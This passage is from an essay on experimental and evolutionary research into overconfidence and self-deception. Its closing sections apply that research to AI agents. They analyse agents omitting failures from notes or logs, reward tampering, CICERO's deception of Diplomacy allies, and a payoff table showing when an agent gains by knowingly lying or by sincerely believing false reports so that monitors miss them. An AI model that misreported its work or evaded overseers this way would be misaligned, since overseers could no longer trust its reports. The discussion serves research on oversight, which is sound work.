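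The difference in the first experiment was no longer statistically significant without one person in the comparison group, who had put their chance at only 5%. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%.

The pleasure of thinking well of oneself can't easily explain the gap, because both groups had the same reason to seek it. In the second experiment, the effect was stronger among people who thought confidence would help persuade employers. The researchers also looked for signs that people wanted to feel less guilty about lying, to enjoy their prospects or to seem consistent, and found none.

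To test whether confidence makes people more persuasive, the experimenters varied it at random by showing each contestant a ball from one of two urns just before the interviews. Contestants in the top two had a 75% chance of seeing a black ball, and the others had a 25% chance. A black ball therefore suggested, but did not prove, that a contestant was in the top two, and two people who had done equally well could see different colours.

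Contestants then sat opposite four employers in turn and told each, in one sentence, their chance of being in the top two. They could not mention the ball. Contestants who had seen a black ball were about 18 percentage points more confident than others who had done as well, and employers rated their chances 5.7 points higher. Each extra point of private confidence therefore raised an employer's estimate by about 0.32 points.

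This is the best evidence for both parts of the hypothesis, because the researchers randomly assigned the motive and the good news. But the combined effect is small. If expecting an interview makes people 4 to 6 points more confident, and each point of confidence raises employers' ratings of them by 0.32 points, their ratings would rise by only 1.3 to 2 points.

Even so, self-deception probably paid in this experiment, because contestants lost so little by it. If a contestant's chance of winning the €15 prize rose by as much as the employer's estimate, she would gain 20 to 30 cents on average. With the reward the researchers used, an extra 4 points of overconfidence would lose her only about one cent. She also had no other decisions that the belief could make worse.

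Roughly half of the effect came from the number that contestants said out loud, and a bluffer could have captured that part by saying a higher number. The other half came from something else about how they looked or sounded, and this is the part for which Trivers's hypothesis requires sincerity.

The researchers also tried to test whether better lie detection makes sincere confidence more valuable. In a third of the sessions, employers read a three-minute lesson on how to spot liars. An error in assigning the balls left very few contestants with misleading news, so the results are weak evidence either way. Taken at face value, they went against the hypothesis, because trained employers responded to contestants' real ability and not to their confidence. The lesson may also have been little use, because employers were taught to watch for fidgeting, and liars who have to think hard tend to fidget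 less.

Schwardmann and van der Weele expect overconfidence to be most common where ability is hard to measure, competition is fierce and success depends on persuasion. They give finance, law and politics as examples.

### Arguing first, believing afterwards

In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) asked online participants 30 general knowledge questions. Half then estimated their own score, with a reward for accuracy. The other half first wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and only then learned that they also had to give an accurate estimate. The essay writers estimated their scores about 0.65 of a question higher.

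Some participants could choose 10 questions and check whether they had answered them correctly. Those who were about to write an essay chose questions they were likely to have answered correctly. More confident participants also wrote more convincing essays. Soldà and colleagues got similar results when they repeated part of the experiment in a laboratory.

They conclude that a motive to persuade made people more confident and that the extra confidence persuaded reviewers. The biased checking is good evidence for the motive because it happened before anyone wrote an essay. The higher estimates are more ambiguous because people gave them after arguing that they had done well, so they may have been trying to justify what they had just written.

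That possibility is older than Trivers's hypothesis. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell someone else that a boring task was enjoyable. People who received $1 later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting, on a scale from −5 to 5, than people who had not told the lie. Among people who received $20, the difference was only 0.4. The usual explanation is that $20 was enough to justify the lie, while people who received $1 needed another reason and decided that the task wasn't so bad.

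Festinger and Carlsmith's result doesn't count against Trivers, even though a larger prize should make self-deception more attractive in the persuasion condition. Their subjects were paid for telling the lie, whether or not they were believed, so $20 gave them no more reason to be convincing than $1 did. The experiment does show that people can change their beliefs after a lie for reasons unrelated to telling it better. That explanation doesn't work for Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment, because people there stated their beliefs before they had told anyone anything.

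### Debaters who draw a side

University debating competitions randomly assign competitors a side of a motion, then give them 15 minutes to prepare. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions at four international competitions.

Just before each debate, the debaters judged whether a factual statement was true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, one statement was that over 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. The debaters also estimated the chance that teams on the motion's side would win most of the debates in the other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the results. They could win money for accurate answers to both questions.

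Before they knew their sides, the two groups had the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by about 7 percentage points on the facts and by about 6 on which side would win elsewhere. After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, these gaps were about 5 and 8 points, which was not a clear change. Most of the remaining factual gap was still there the next day.

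Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either. The gap on the facts was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap on winning fell from 9 points to 5, but that change could be due to chance. Debaters had a slightly lower chance of winning the prize than the competition's judges, who had no side to defend (about 65% against 69%). That would cost debaters about 19 cents with the small prize and €2 with the large one, although some of the difference may be because the judges knew more.

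Debaters with above-average experience had a factual gap of about 4 points, compared with 10 among the others, but both groups were equally biased about which side would win. The judges, who were mostly experienced debaters themselves, predicted the size of the confidence gap almost exactly. So people can persuade themselves in this way even when they know that others do.

The effects were smaller than in most laboratory studies of people who have to argue a case. To compare them, Schwardmann and colleagues divided each effect by the standard deviation of people's answers. In one of the studies they compared, Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) asked pairs of people to negotiate a settlement in a court case, each taking one side. Pairs disagreed more about what was fair if they knew their side before they read the evidence.

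| What people had to do | Effect of the motive on beliefs (standard deviations) | Effect of the beliefs on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Settle a court case, 1995 | 1.09 and 0.93 | Not measured |
| Settle a court case, 2019 replication | 0.65 and 0.39 | Not measured |
| Convince employers face to face | 0.31 | Positive, after random good news |
| Convince reviewers in an essay | 0.11 | Positive |
| Win a debate: beliefs about facts | 0.26 | Positive but uncertain |
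| Win a debate: beliefs about who will win | 0.23 | Positive but uncertain |

The replication of the court case found about half the original effect. The two studies of how people rated their own test results, which are closest to the situation of the student and her interviewer, also found some of the smaller effects. The large figures from the 1990s are therefore a poor guide to how much people deceive themselves in a job interview. Strong beliefs also may not help in a negotiation, because two people who are both sure they are in the right are less willing to compromise.

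### Does the belief help, or only the arguments?

The debates give strong evidence that having to argue for a position changes people's beliefs, but much weaker evidence that the changed beliefs help them persuade others. Debaters who drew a side they already agreed with got slightly higher scores, but the link was marginally significant. They may also have scored better because they already knew more arguments for that side.

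Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber have a different explanation for why people persuade themselves. They think human reasoning evolved to persuade others, so people mainly look for arguments for their own side. People come to believe what those arguments support, but only as a by-product. On this view, listeners respond to the arguments, and the speaker would be just as convincing if she didn't believe them.

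The debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the gap in beliefs about who would win, but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs. The imbalance affects beliefs because people don't correct for having looked mainly for arguments on one side, just as Conlon's participants didn't correct for having talked mainly about their successes. Schwardmann and colleagues say they can't distinguish between this account and Trivers's with their data.

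The debates fit the by-product account better in one respect, which is that everyone in the room knows the sides are assigned at random. The judges therefore have no reason to look for signs of insincerity, and debaters have nothing to hide from them. If people deceived themselves only when sincerity was useful, they should not do it here. Trivers could answer that people evolved a general habit of believing what they argue for, because for most of history they rarely argued for a randomly assigned side. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since it allows self-deception even where nobody could gain from it.

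The results of the Munich interviews are harder to explain as a by-product of looking for arguments. Contestants could say only one sentence, so they had no use for arguments, yet they still became more confident when they expected to persuade someone. They may have searched their answers for reasons to think they had done well, but good arguments can't explain why employers responded to confidence that the contestants had not put into words.

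For evidence outside competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues point to research showing that financial advisers invest their own money in the poorly performing funds they earn commission for selling. They also suggest that self-persuasion may explain why sales staff at mortgage companies did badly with their own houses around the 2007–08 financial crisis. Bénabou's groupthink model instead explains similar evidence by people's stake in the outcome. If the need to persuade is the reason, salespeople should be more deluded than colleagues who have as much to lose but never meet a customer. But that difference could also arise because people who already believe in a product may be more willing to take a job selling it.

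## How overconfidence can win contests: evolutionary games

Overconfidence can also help a contestant when it fools no one else. *The evolution of overconfidence*, a 2011 paper by the political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler, describes a contest in which each side judges the other by its real strength, however confident that other side feels. An overconfident contestant gains in this model by claiming resources that a more cautious rival would not claim.

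The model is an evolutionary game. Contestants inherit a strategy rather than working out the best one, and the types that earn more leave more offspring. A type is stable if, when nearly everyone belongs to it, a rare newcomer of another type would do worse.

### The contest

Suppose Cara and a rival both find a fruit tree, and each decides whether to claim it. The tree is worth v, and a fight costs each side c. Cara's payoffs are:

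| | Rival claims | Rival doesn't claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cara claims and is stronger | v − c | v |
| Cara claims and is weaker | −c | v |
| Cara doesn't claim | 0 | 0 |

Cara's real strength is S, but she thinks it is S + k. If k is above zero she is overconfident, and if it is below zero she is underconfident. Her rival's real strength is T, but she sees it as T + e, where e is a random error. She claims the tree if she thinks she is the stronger, which means

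S + k > T + e

Her rival follows the same rule. His view of Cara depends on her real strength and his own error, but not on k.

Overconfidence helps in this model only because of these errors. In *Evolution*, a commentary on the model, van Veelen and Nowak (2011) point out that if both sides could judge each other perfectly, each should fight when stronger and concede when weaker. Overconfidence would then only lead Cara into fights with stronger rivals who never back down. But if rivals make mistakes, some will overrate her and leave her the tree, and she can benefit from that only if she claims it.

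### A worked example

Suppose the tree is worth 10 points and each side loses 4 points by fighting. Cara's real strength is 50. Everyone misjudges a rival's strength by exactly 10, too high half the time and too low the other half. An accurate Cara thinks her strength is 50, and an overconfident Cara thinks it is 60.

Suppose Cara meets a rival whose strength is 44. She sees him as either 34 or 54, so she claims half the time if she is accurate and every time if she is overconfident. He sees her as either 40 or 60, so he claims half the time. When she claims, she gets 10 points if he doesn't claim and 6 if he does, because she then has to fight and wins. That averages 8 points per claim, so against him she averages 4 points if she is accurate and 8 if she is overconfident.

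An accurate Cara never claims against a rival of strength 64, but an overconfident Cara claims half the time. The rival never sees her as stronger than 60, so whenever she claims, she has to fight, and she always loses. Her average payoff is −2.

| Rival's strength | Accurate Cara, accurate rivals | Overconfident Cara, accurate rivals | Accurate Cara, overconfident rivals | Overconfident Cara, overconfident rivals |
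|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 44 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 56 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2 | −2 |
| 64 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Overconfident players score higher than accurate ones against both kinds of rival, so overconfidence spreads. But once everyone is overconfident, Cara averages 2.4 points instead of the 3.1 she would get if everyone were accurate, because there are more fights. Selection favours whoever does better than the others, even if the population ends up worse off.

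### When overconfidence spreads

In this example, overconfidence changes Cara's behavior against only two groups of rivals. Suppose she is equally likely to meet a rival of any strength, and most rivals judge strength accurately.

- Rivals up to 10 points weaker than she is claim half the time. An extra claim against them gains her v − c/2 on average.
- Rivals between 10 and 20 points stronger always claim. An extra claim against them loses her c.

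She makes equally many extra claims against each group, so overconfidence pays if v − c/2 is more than c, or

v/c > 3/2

*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) gives the same threshold for the version of the game with two possible errors. If a tree is worth 10, overconfidence spreads when fighting lowers a contestant's payoff by 4, but not when the reduction is 8.

Cara's overconfidence won't grow forever. If everyone already overrates themselves by 10, any more confidence would only lead her to make extra claims against stronger rivals who are certain to fight. In this version, the stable amount of overconfidence equals the size of the error, so if people misjudged each other by 20 points, they would come to overrate themselves by 20.

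If errors can be of any size, the threshold falls to about 0.7, according to Johnson and colleagues. Overconfidence can then spread even when a fight costs more than the tree is worth. To see roughly why, suppose Cara meets a rival who looks exactly as strong as she is and is in fact very close in strength. He backs off half the time. If he doesn't, she wins about half of the fights. On average, claiming the tree gains her 3v/4 and costs her c/2, so she should claim it if v/c is above about 0.67. If she judged strength accurately and claimed only when she thought she was stronger, she would give up many such trees.

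When fights are very costly, it is better to be underconfident. An underconfident Cara gives up some trees that weaker rivals would have left to her, losing v each time. But she avoids some claims against slightly stronger rivals, who fight half the time, and each of those claims would have lost her (c − v)/2 on average. In the version with errors of exactly 10, underconfidence therefore spreads if a fight costs more than three times what the tree is worth. Accuracy is stable between that point and the threshold for overconfidence.

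Van Veelen and Nowak add that the game can produce a stable mixture of overconfident and underconfident people. As an extreme case, suppose rivals are so evenly matched that either could win, the tree is worth 10 points, and a fight takes 10 points from each rival. Overconfident people always claim the tree. Underconfident people never do, so they always score zero. When two overconfident people meet, each averages −5 points, but an overconfident person who meets an underconfident one gets 10. If fewer than two thirds of the population are overconfident, the overconfident average more than zero and become more common. If more than two thirds are, they fight each other too often and become rarer. At exactly two thirds, both types average zero.

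Overconfidence can also spread when it lowers the average payoff. Van Veelen and Nowak give the example of people who think they are good at roulette. As a group they lose money, but the biggest winners will be people who played a lot. If only the biggest winners leave offspring, selection favours the gamblers.

*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) found a similar result in simulated wars between states, where overconfident states came to predominate over unbiased and underconfident ones. As with Cara, their success doesn't mean the wars made them better off overall.

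### Bold action or false belief?

Now suppose Cara knows that her strength is 50 and weighs the odds instead of claiming whenever she thinks she is stronger. If a rival looks like a 54, he is really a 44 or a 64. If she claims the tree, she gains 8 points on average in the first case and loses 4 in the second. If both are equally likely, she expects to gain 2 points, so she claims it. If he looks like a 66, he is really a 56 or a 76. She would gain 3 points or lose 4, so she leaves the tree alone.

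An overconfident Cara does the same. She thinks her strength is 60, so she claims against a rival of strength 54 and not against one of 66. The only difference is that she believes she will beat the first rival, while the accurate Cara knows she may well not. Natural selection can't favour either one for her behaviour in these contests, since both make the same choices and earn the same points.

Van Veelen and Nowak noticed this when the model came out, and left it to future research to decide which description fits people better. Two years later, in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) made it part of a broader criticism. They distinguish a cognitive bias, a distortion in what someone believes, from an outcome bias, a departure from the best behaviour. Overconfident Cara has a cognitive bias but no outcome bias, because she makes the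 best choices available to her. They argue that explanations based on success in conflicts are still inadequate, as is Trivers's explanation, and that researchers must keep the two kinds of bias apart, since showing that evolution favours bold claims doesn't show that it favours false beliefs.

People often act boldly on accurate beliefs. In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) imagine a bet with a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1. Someone who knows these odds should take the bet, even though she will almost always lose. An observer who saw only that she kept betting and losing might wrongly conclude that she was overconfident.

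The same reasoning applies to a woman who sees something long and thin on a forest path. If treating a snake as a stick is ten times as bad as treating a stick as a snake, she should tread carefully whenever she thinks the chance of a snake is above 9%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and if missing a snake were only twice as bad, it would be 33%. A small difference in how bad the mistakes are can therefore change behaviour a lot. Efferson and colleagues likewise found that the largest effects in their model came from making one of two equally bad mistakes slightly worse.

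They also allowed for people who unknowingly misread evidence in one direction. Unless that bias was strong, people's beliefs usually still moved towards the truth as they learned more. In an accompanying experiment, unequal costs changed people's choices, but a cue meant to trigger a supposedly evolved bias, the readiness to see someone's intentions behind events, had no detectable effect. The experiment tested only one bias and one cue, but it suggests that experimenters trying to explain bold or cautious behaviour should look at the costs before assuming a false belief.

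### Why evolution might still favour the false belief

Johnson, Fowler and colleagues reply that real people can't easily do what the accurate Cara does. She has to know how often she misjudges rivals, how often they back off and how much she would lose by fighting, and then combine all this correctly. People rarely have such information, and they could get the calculation wrong. An overconfident Cara can make equally good decisions with much less information.

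They add several reasons why evolution in particular might have produced a bias instead of careful calculation. A bias may need less energy to build or run, allow a faster response, or be easier to evolve from what the brain already has. Even if careful calculation would be better in the end, a species may be unable to evolve it if every intermediate step leaves the species worse off.

These are good reasons to expect a shortcut, but the shortcut need not be a false belief. Cara could follow the rule "claim unless the rival looks more than 10 points stronger". This is as quick as "claim if I'm stronger" and lets her keep believing that her strength is 50. The reply works best if she already uses a general rule, such as "act if you expect to win", for many kinds of decisions. It might then be easier for evolution to change one belief than to change the rule.

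But a changed belief would also affect decisions where boldness is a mistake. Suppose Cara faces the same five accurate rivals in a contest where a fight deducts 40 points instead of 4. If she follows the simple rule, she loses 0.5 points on average when she is accurate and 5.5 when she overrates herself by 10. The false belief is therefore a good shortcut only if losing does little harm in most of her contests, or if her confidence falls when a fight would do more harm.

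Some small birds take more risks to find food towards the end of the day, when they urgently need energy for the night. Johnson and colleagues treat this as evidence that the best amount of bias varies with the situation. But the birds' greater need for food explains the behaviour at least as well, without any false beliefs about danger.

A model like Johnson and Fowler's can't settle the question, because a contestant's outcome in it depends only on what she does. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) traces this to a preference among economists and evolutionary biologists for studying behaviour rather than beliefs. Marshall and colleagues suggest studying what a bias is for together with the mental mechanisms that produce it. They admit that evidence will be hard to collect, since only the person with the bias experiences it.

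Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people what they believe and rewarding them only for accuracy, which gives them no reason to be bold. In the Munich experiment with job interviews, even the people who knew nothing about the coming interviews overrated themselves when asked this way, so their overconfidence was in their beliefs and not just in their actions. But the experiment doesn't show why they were overconfident. They may have inherited the tendency from ancestors whose overconfidence helped them win contests, or they may simply have enjoyed thinking well of themselves.

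To test the contest explanation more directly, an experimenter could have people play Cara's game, vary the cost of a fight, and pay them to estimate their own strength. If people weigh costs accurately, only their claims should change. If their confidence responds to the stakes, their estimates should change too. If they have a fixed bias, they should keep overrating themselves and making bold claims even when fights become ruinous.

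The theory predicts overconfidence where success would bring large gains and failure would do little harm. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson argues that matching this prediction to existing psychological data on optimism raises conceptual problems, and that some of the evidence goes against it.

### When rivals respond to confidence

A false belief would matter more if rivals could see it. Suppose Cara's overconfidence shows in her posture, so every rival overrates her by 10 points on top of his usual error. Against the five accurate rivals in the first table, she would then average 4.6 points instead of 3.5. The rival of 44 would never claim, and the rival of 64 would back off half the time. An accurate Cara who made the same claims but looked doubtful would still average 3.5.

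The extra 1.1 points come from persuasion, which Johnson and Fowler leave out. Byrne and Kurland had studied it ten years earlier in *Self-deception in an Evolutionary Game* (2001). They tested Trivers's idea against the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran's objection that self-deception does more harm than good. They used a version of the hawk–dove game, a standard contest in biology in which a hawk is prepared to fight and a dove backs down.

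Each player's mind has two parts, which Byrne and Kurland call daemons. The hunger daemon assesses what the player could gain from the encounter, and the fear daemon assesses what the player could lose. When the two disagree, the player is conflicted about whether to fight. Types of player differ in how they resolve this conflict, and some of these resolutions count as self-deception.

Each player then sends the other a signal, updates her beliefs based on the signal she receives, and commits to being a hawk or a dove. Self-deception can change a player's beliefs before the signals are sent, when it can affect what she shows her rival, or afterwards, when it can affect only her own decision, much as overconfidence does in Johnson and Fowler's game.

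The self-deceiving types did better than the type that didn't deceive itself, which supports Trivers. Byrne and Kurland also checked how much this result depended on how finely players could distinguish situations and on how much a player's signals influenced the other's beliefs. The influence of signals matters most for the comparison with Trivers, because the employers in Munich responded only weakly to extra confidence. A model in which rivals are easily impressed would therefore overstate the benefit of self-deception.

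Byrne and Kurland give their players something that can reasonably count as self-deception, because one part of the player's mind registers the danger and another part overrides it. Johnson and Fowler's contestants, however, are overconfident without being self-deceived. They start life with the wrong estimate of their strength and have no information that they avoid or dismiss.

### Beliefs and actions that evolve apart

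Later models let beliefs and actions evolve separately. In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, players have a belief about how the other will behave, and may then reason a few steps further before they act. When this extra reasoning could evolve, players became too optimistic about others, but their actions mostly stayed more cautious than their beliefs. The most common type of player reasoned two steps ahead. A biased belief can survive in this model because the extra reasoning limits the harm it does. The model doesn't explain why people would overrate themselves, because the optimism is about others.

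In *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, Dawson and de Meza study people who overrate themselves but are also loss averse, so a loss matters more to them than an equal gain. Overconfidence makes them more willing to act, but loss aversion offsets this. Someone with both might tell everyone that she would win a fight and still avoid fighting. Dawson and de Meza also point out that Trivers's account doesn't explain why listeners believe sincere people when so many sincere people are deceiving themselves.

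People can also act boldly without overrating themselves. In *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, members of a group repeatedly choose between an action that helps the others and a more selfish one. Once they have settled into their roles, those who take the selfish action do better. Evolution therefore favours individuals who find the selfish action more rewarding than its real benefits justify, because they are more likely to end up taking it. If Cara were like this, she would claim more trees because she liked claiming them, while still judging her own strength accurately.

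## What the models predict for trained AI agents

Natural selection can spread a false belief if those who hold it leave more offspring. Developers train AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, through a somewhat similar process called reinforcement learning. The agent tries different outputs, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If a false belief led to higher scores, training might strengthen it even if no one intended that.

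*Truthful AI* (2021) makes a version of this argument. It defines an honest AI system as one that states only what it believes. Suppose developers reward a system for honesty, but also for making a certain false statement, perhaps because customers like to hear it. The system can earn both rewards only if it comes to believe the statement. A developer might even create such beliefs on purpose, so that its product can mislead customers while still being honest in this sense.

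Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, reply that a truly honest agent would not do this. They imagine a detective who wants to join a flat-earth society that tests new members with a lie detector. He takes a pill that makes him believe the earth is flat, and passes. He is sincere when he speaks, but taking the pill was part of a plan to deceive, so the whole act is dishonest.

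This deals with an agent that deludes itself on purpose, but not with one that gets a false belief from its training, since that agent never planned anything. The trained agent is more like Suze, another of Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' characters, who is so keen to please a friend that she notices only what is good about his music. They think she shouldn't simply praise the music if he is about to take it to a producer, because she knows she is prone to this bias. An AI system with no evidence of its own bias would not have this reason to be careful.

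Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues on its alignment blog that a model that holds false beliefs openly gives its operators something to act on. That helps if the operators can see that the belief is false. But if they haven't checked the work themselves, an agent that sincerely but wrongly reports success gives them less warning than one that is lying.

### Was CICERO sincere?

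Meta built CICERO to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. According to *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), Meta said that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, but CICERO did attack them.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) explains that CICERO plans its moves and then writes messages that fit the plan. If the plan later changes, CICERO breaks a promise that matched its plan when it made the promise. Some people interested in AI safety therefore see it as sincere but wrong about what it would do later. An overseer who could read its plans would find no lie in them, but its messages would still mislead its allies.

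Park and colleagues disagree. In one game, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England there, and then told Germany that England had fallen for it and that they could attack. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO can't just have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal before making the promise. Another time, when a technical fault had kept it offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

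The North Sea messages are strong evidence against reading CICERO as sincere in that game. Its plan could in principle have changed twice, and a record of the moves it was planning when it wrote each message would show whether it did.

Even if CICERO was sincere, it need not have deceived itself. A student who plans to revise and then doesn't was wrong about what she would do, but she may not have distorted any evidence. CICERO's false forecasts of its own moves would resemble self-deception only if training favoured them because they made its promises more convincing. Wongkamjan and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. When copies of CICERO played each other, the most useful kind of message gained a player only about 0.2 more territories than random messages did, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. If convincing messages gained so little, training would have done little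 to favour false forecasts, though such messages may matter more against people.

### Notes from one session to the next

Economists and biologists built these models for people and animals, so the predictions below are inferences from them, except those attributed to a named work on AI.

An agent on a long job may work in sessions, starting each one by reading notes from the last. The session that writes the notes is like Self 0 in Bénabou and Tirole's memory game, and the session that reads them is like Self 1. The game predicts slanted notes only if the first session gains when the second is misinformed.

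Suppose finishing the job is worth 100 points and another session uses computing time worth 50 points. At the end of the first session, the agent runs a test, which it fails half the time. Its chance of finishing the job is 55% if it fails the test and 85% if it passes.

If developers give both sessions the same score, both gain from carrying on whenever the chance of success is above 50%. Hiding a failed test then achieves nothing, and would do harm if the failure meant that the real chance was only 40%, so the model predicts honest notes.

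Suppose the developers raise the second session's penalty for computing time by 25% to discourage waste. The second session will then carry on only if it puts the chance of success above 62.5%. If the notes include the failed test, it stops, and the first session loses an expected 5 points (55 − 50). If the notes leave it out, the second session carries on. It does so even if it has learned that the notes never include failures, because it then puts the chance at the average, 70%. Training would therefore tend to favour notes that leave failures out.

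A single score for the whole job removes this conflict, but the conflict could return if earlier training had made the agent give up too easily. Hiding the failure would then raise the score for the whole job until training corrected the habit of giving up. The models predict that the agent, like people, would hide mild failures and report disastrous ones.

### Trusting an incomplete log

Even without any conflict, an agent will overrate itself if it trusts a selective log, as in Fudenberg and colleagues' model. Suppose it succeeds at half of its tasks and logs every success but only 40% of its failures. After 100 tasks, the log shows 50 successes and 20 failures, a success rate of 71%. The rate will stay near 71% after another 10,000 tasks because the log will still omit the same share of failures.

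If the agent has instructions to pass a task to a person whenever its chance of success is below 60%, it will keep tasks it should pass on. Like the overconfident student on joint projects, it may also blame a partner for shared failures and take over work the partner does just as well.

This requires only that the agent treat the log as a fair sample. The gaps may have an innocent cause, such as crashes that end a session before the agent can write anything down. They would be closer to motivated memory if training had favoured them because they made the agent more confident and confident agents scored higher. Developers could check whether failures that didn't involve a crash are also missing from the log.

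### Rewarding an agent for what it observes

In Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, people believe what is pleasant even though it leads to worse decisions. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of that pleasure is a reward that depends on what the agent observes or expects, regardless of the facts. Most training that scores an agent's finished work gives no such reward, so the theory predicts no bias in those cases.

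AI researchers have studied a related problem. In an example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees there. It can also stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. It gets the highest reward by covering its view with them and then going to the goal area.

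*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a more general version by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in which an agent can use a "delusion box" to change any of its observations. They argue, but do not fully prove, that reward-seeking agents would use the box and that knowledge-seeking agents would not do so consistently.

An agent that needs accurate observations to do its work has less reason to falsify them, just as Akerlof and Dickens's factory worker has less reason to convince herself that her job is safe once she can buy a helmet. This deterrent disappears if the reward depends on a separate camera that the agent doesn't need for its work.

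But covering the lens doesn't have to change what the agent believes. The agent may keep track of where the real diamonds are, because it can still remove the pictures and look. It would then resemble the cold-water volunteers, who produced favorable evidence about their hearts, more than the worker who feels safe.

One proposed solution is to reward the agent for what it believes about the diamonds instead of what it sees. This could create wishful thinking if the reward also shaped the beliefs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* avoids this with an agent that judges every plan by its current way of forming beliefs, so it gains nothing by planning to change how it forms them. The solution also requires the reward system to read the agent's beliefs correctly.

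### Convincing an overseer

Of these models, Trivers's hypothesis applies most directly to AI oversight. Overseers can read an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer) or use a probe (a small classifier that reads information from the model's internal activations). If they penalise signs of conscious lying, an agent that believes its own false reports has an advantage.

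Suppose an agent has tried and failed to fix a program. It scores 10 points if the overseer accepts its report that the fix works, −20 if the overseer catches the false report, and 4 if it admits the failure. If the agent sincerely believes that the fix works, the overseer catches the false report only 5% of the time, but the agent loses 3 or 6 points by building other work on the faulty program.

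| What the overseer catches | Lie knowingly | Believe it, losing 3 points | Believe it, losing 6 points | Admit failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all false reports | 8.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 30% of knowing lies, 5% of sincere errors | 1 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 30% of all false reports | 1 | −2 | −5 | 4 |

When the overseer is bad at catching lies, the agent scores highest by knowingly lying. When a monitor catches only knowing lies, the agent scores highest by holding the false belief, but only if the belief does little harm. If the belief does more harm, or if the overseer tests the program itself and so catches sincere errors too, the agent scores highest by admitting failure.

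Training must also be able to produce the false belief. A model probably uses much of the same knowledge to write a fix and to judge whether it works, so a convenient false belief may be hard to create without making the model a worse programmer. Teaching the model to admit failure or to lie less detectably may be easier. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training with lie detectors can lead to either result. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* reports that language models learned to tell biased evaluators falsehoods, and argues that the models did not believe them.

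An agent can also stay sincere by not looking for problems. If it never tests the fix, it can truthfully say that it knows of no problem. Training may produce this habit more easily than a false belief, because training only has to change what the agent does. *Truthful AI* proposes a standard that would cover this case. A system would be at fault for a statement if it could feasibly have recognised that the statement was too likely to be false, even if it believed the statement.

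Von Hippel and Trivers think people may keep the truth outside awareness, where it can still guide them. An agent might likewise keep the truth out of its chain of thought but still use it. That would hide the truth from an overseer who only reads the text, but a probe might find it. To be safe from a good probe, the agent would have to lose the truth altogether, which would harm its later work more than keeping the truth out of its chain of thought.

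### Bold bids and confident answers

When agents compete for tasks and developers keep those that earn the most, Johnson and Fowler's model predicts that agents will bid boldly if they gain a lot by winning and lose little by failing. It doesn't predict that they will hold false beliefs, because an agent that knows its limits can make the same bids. Agents can also win by lying. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competing for contracts mostly lied knowingly.

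Suppose a model scores 1 point for a confident answer that is right, loses a quarter of a point for one that is wrong, and gets nothing for saying it isn't sure. It maximizes its average score by answering confidently whenever its chance of being right is above 20%. If it lost 3 points for a wrong answer, the threshold would be 75%. A model that sounds sure of an answer with a 30% chance of being right may therefore have judged that chance accurately and be responding to a badly designed reward.

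The reward would favour a changed belief only under the conditions Trivers's hypothesis requires, for example if raters penalised a model that sounded confident but showed signs of doubt. Researchers could look for a changed belief by asking the model how likely it is to be right and scoring only the accuracy of that estimate.

### Groups of agents

In Bénabou's groupthink model, denial spreads only because people benefit from feeling hopeful before the results arrive. The model therefore predicts that agents that merely share a reward will accept bad news. Denial could spread among them only if their reward also depended on what they expected before the results were known.

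Selective reporting is a simpler way for a group to go wrong, and it doesn't require any agent to deny anything. If an agent reports all 50 of its successes but only 20 of its 50 failures, a coordinator that trusts the report will estimate its success rate at 71% instead of 50%. If the coordinator also drops 60% of the failures it hears about, the next reader will estimate 86%, and after a third such summary the estimate will be 94%.

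*Truthful AI* compares a system of many parts to a company whose spokesperson makes a statement that she believes but her colleagues know is false. We might say the company lied, although she didn't. Similarly, a monitor that checks only the agent writing the final report could miss that other agents know the report is false.

### Where the analogy breaks down

In the memory game, Self 0 chooses what to forget, but an AI agent doesn't choose its training. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues say it is unclear whether an AI can directly change its own beliefs, though it may be able to influence them. An agent that edits its own notes is closest to the memory game, while beliefs produced by training are more like the inherited beliefs in the evolutionary models.

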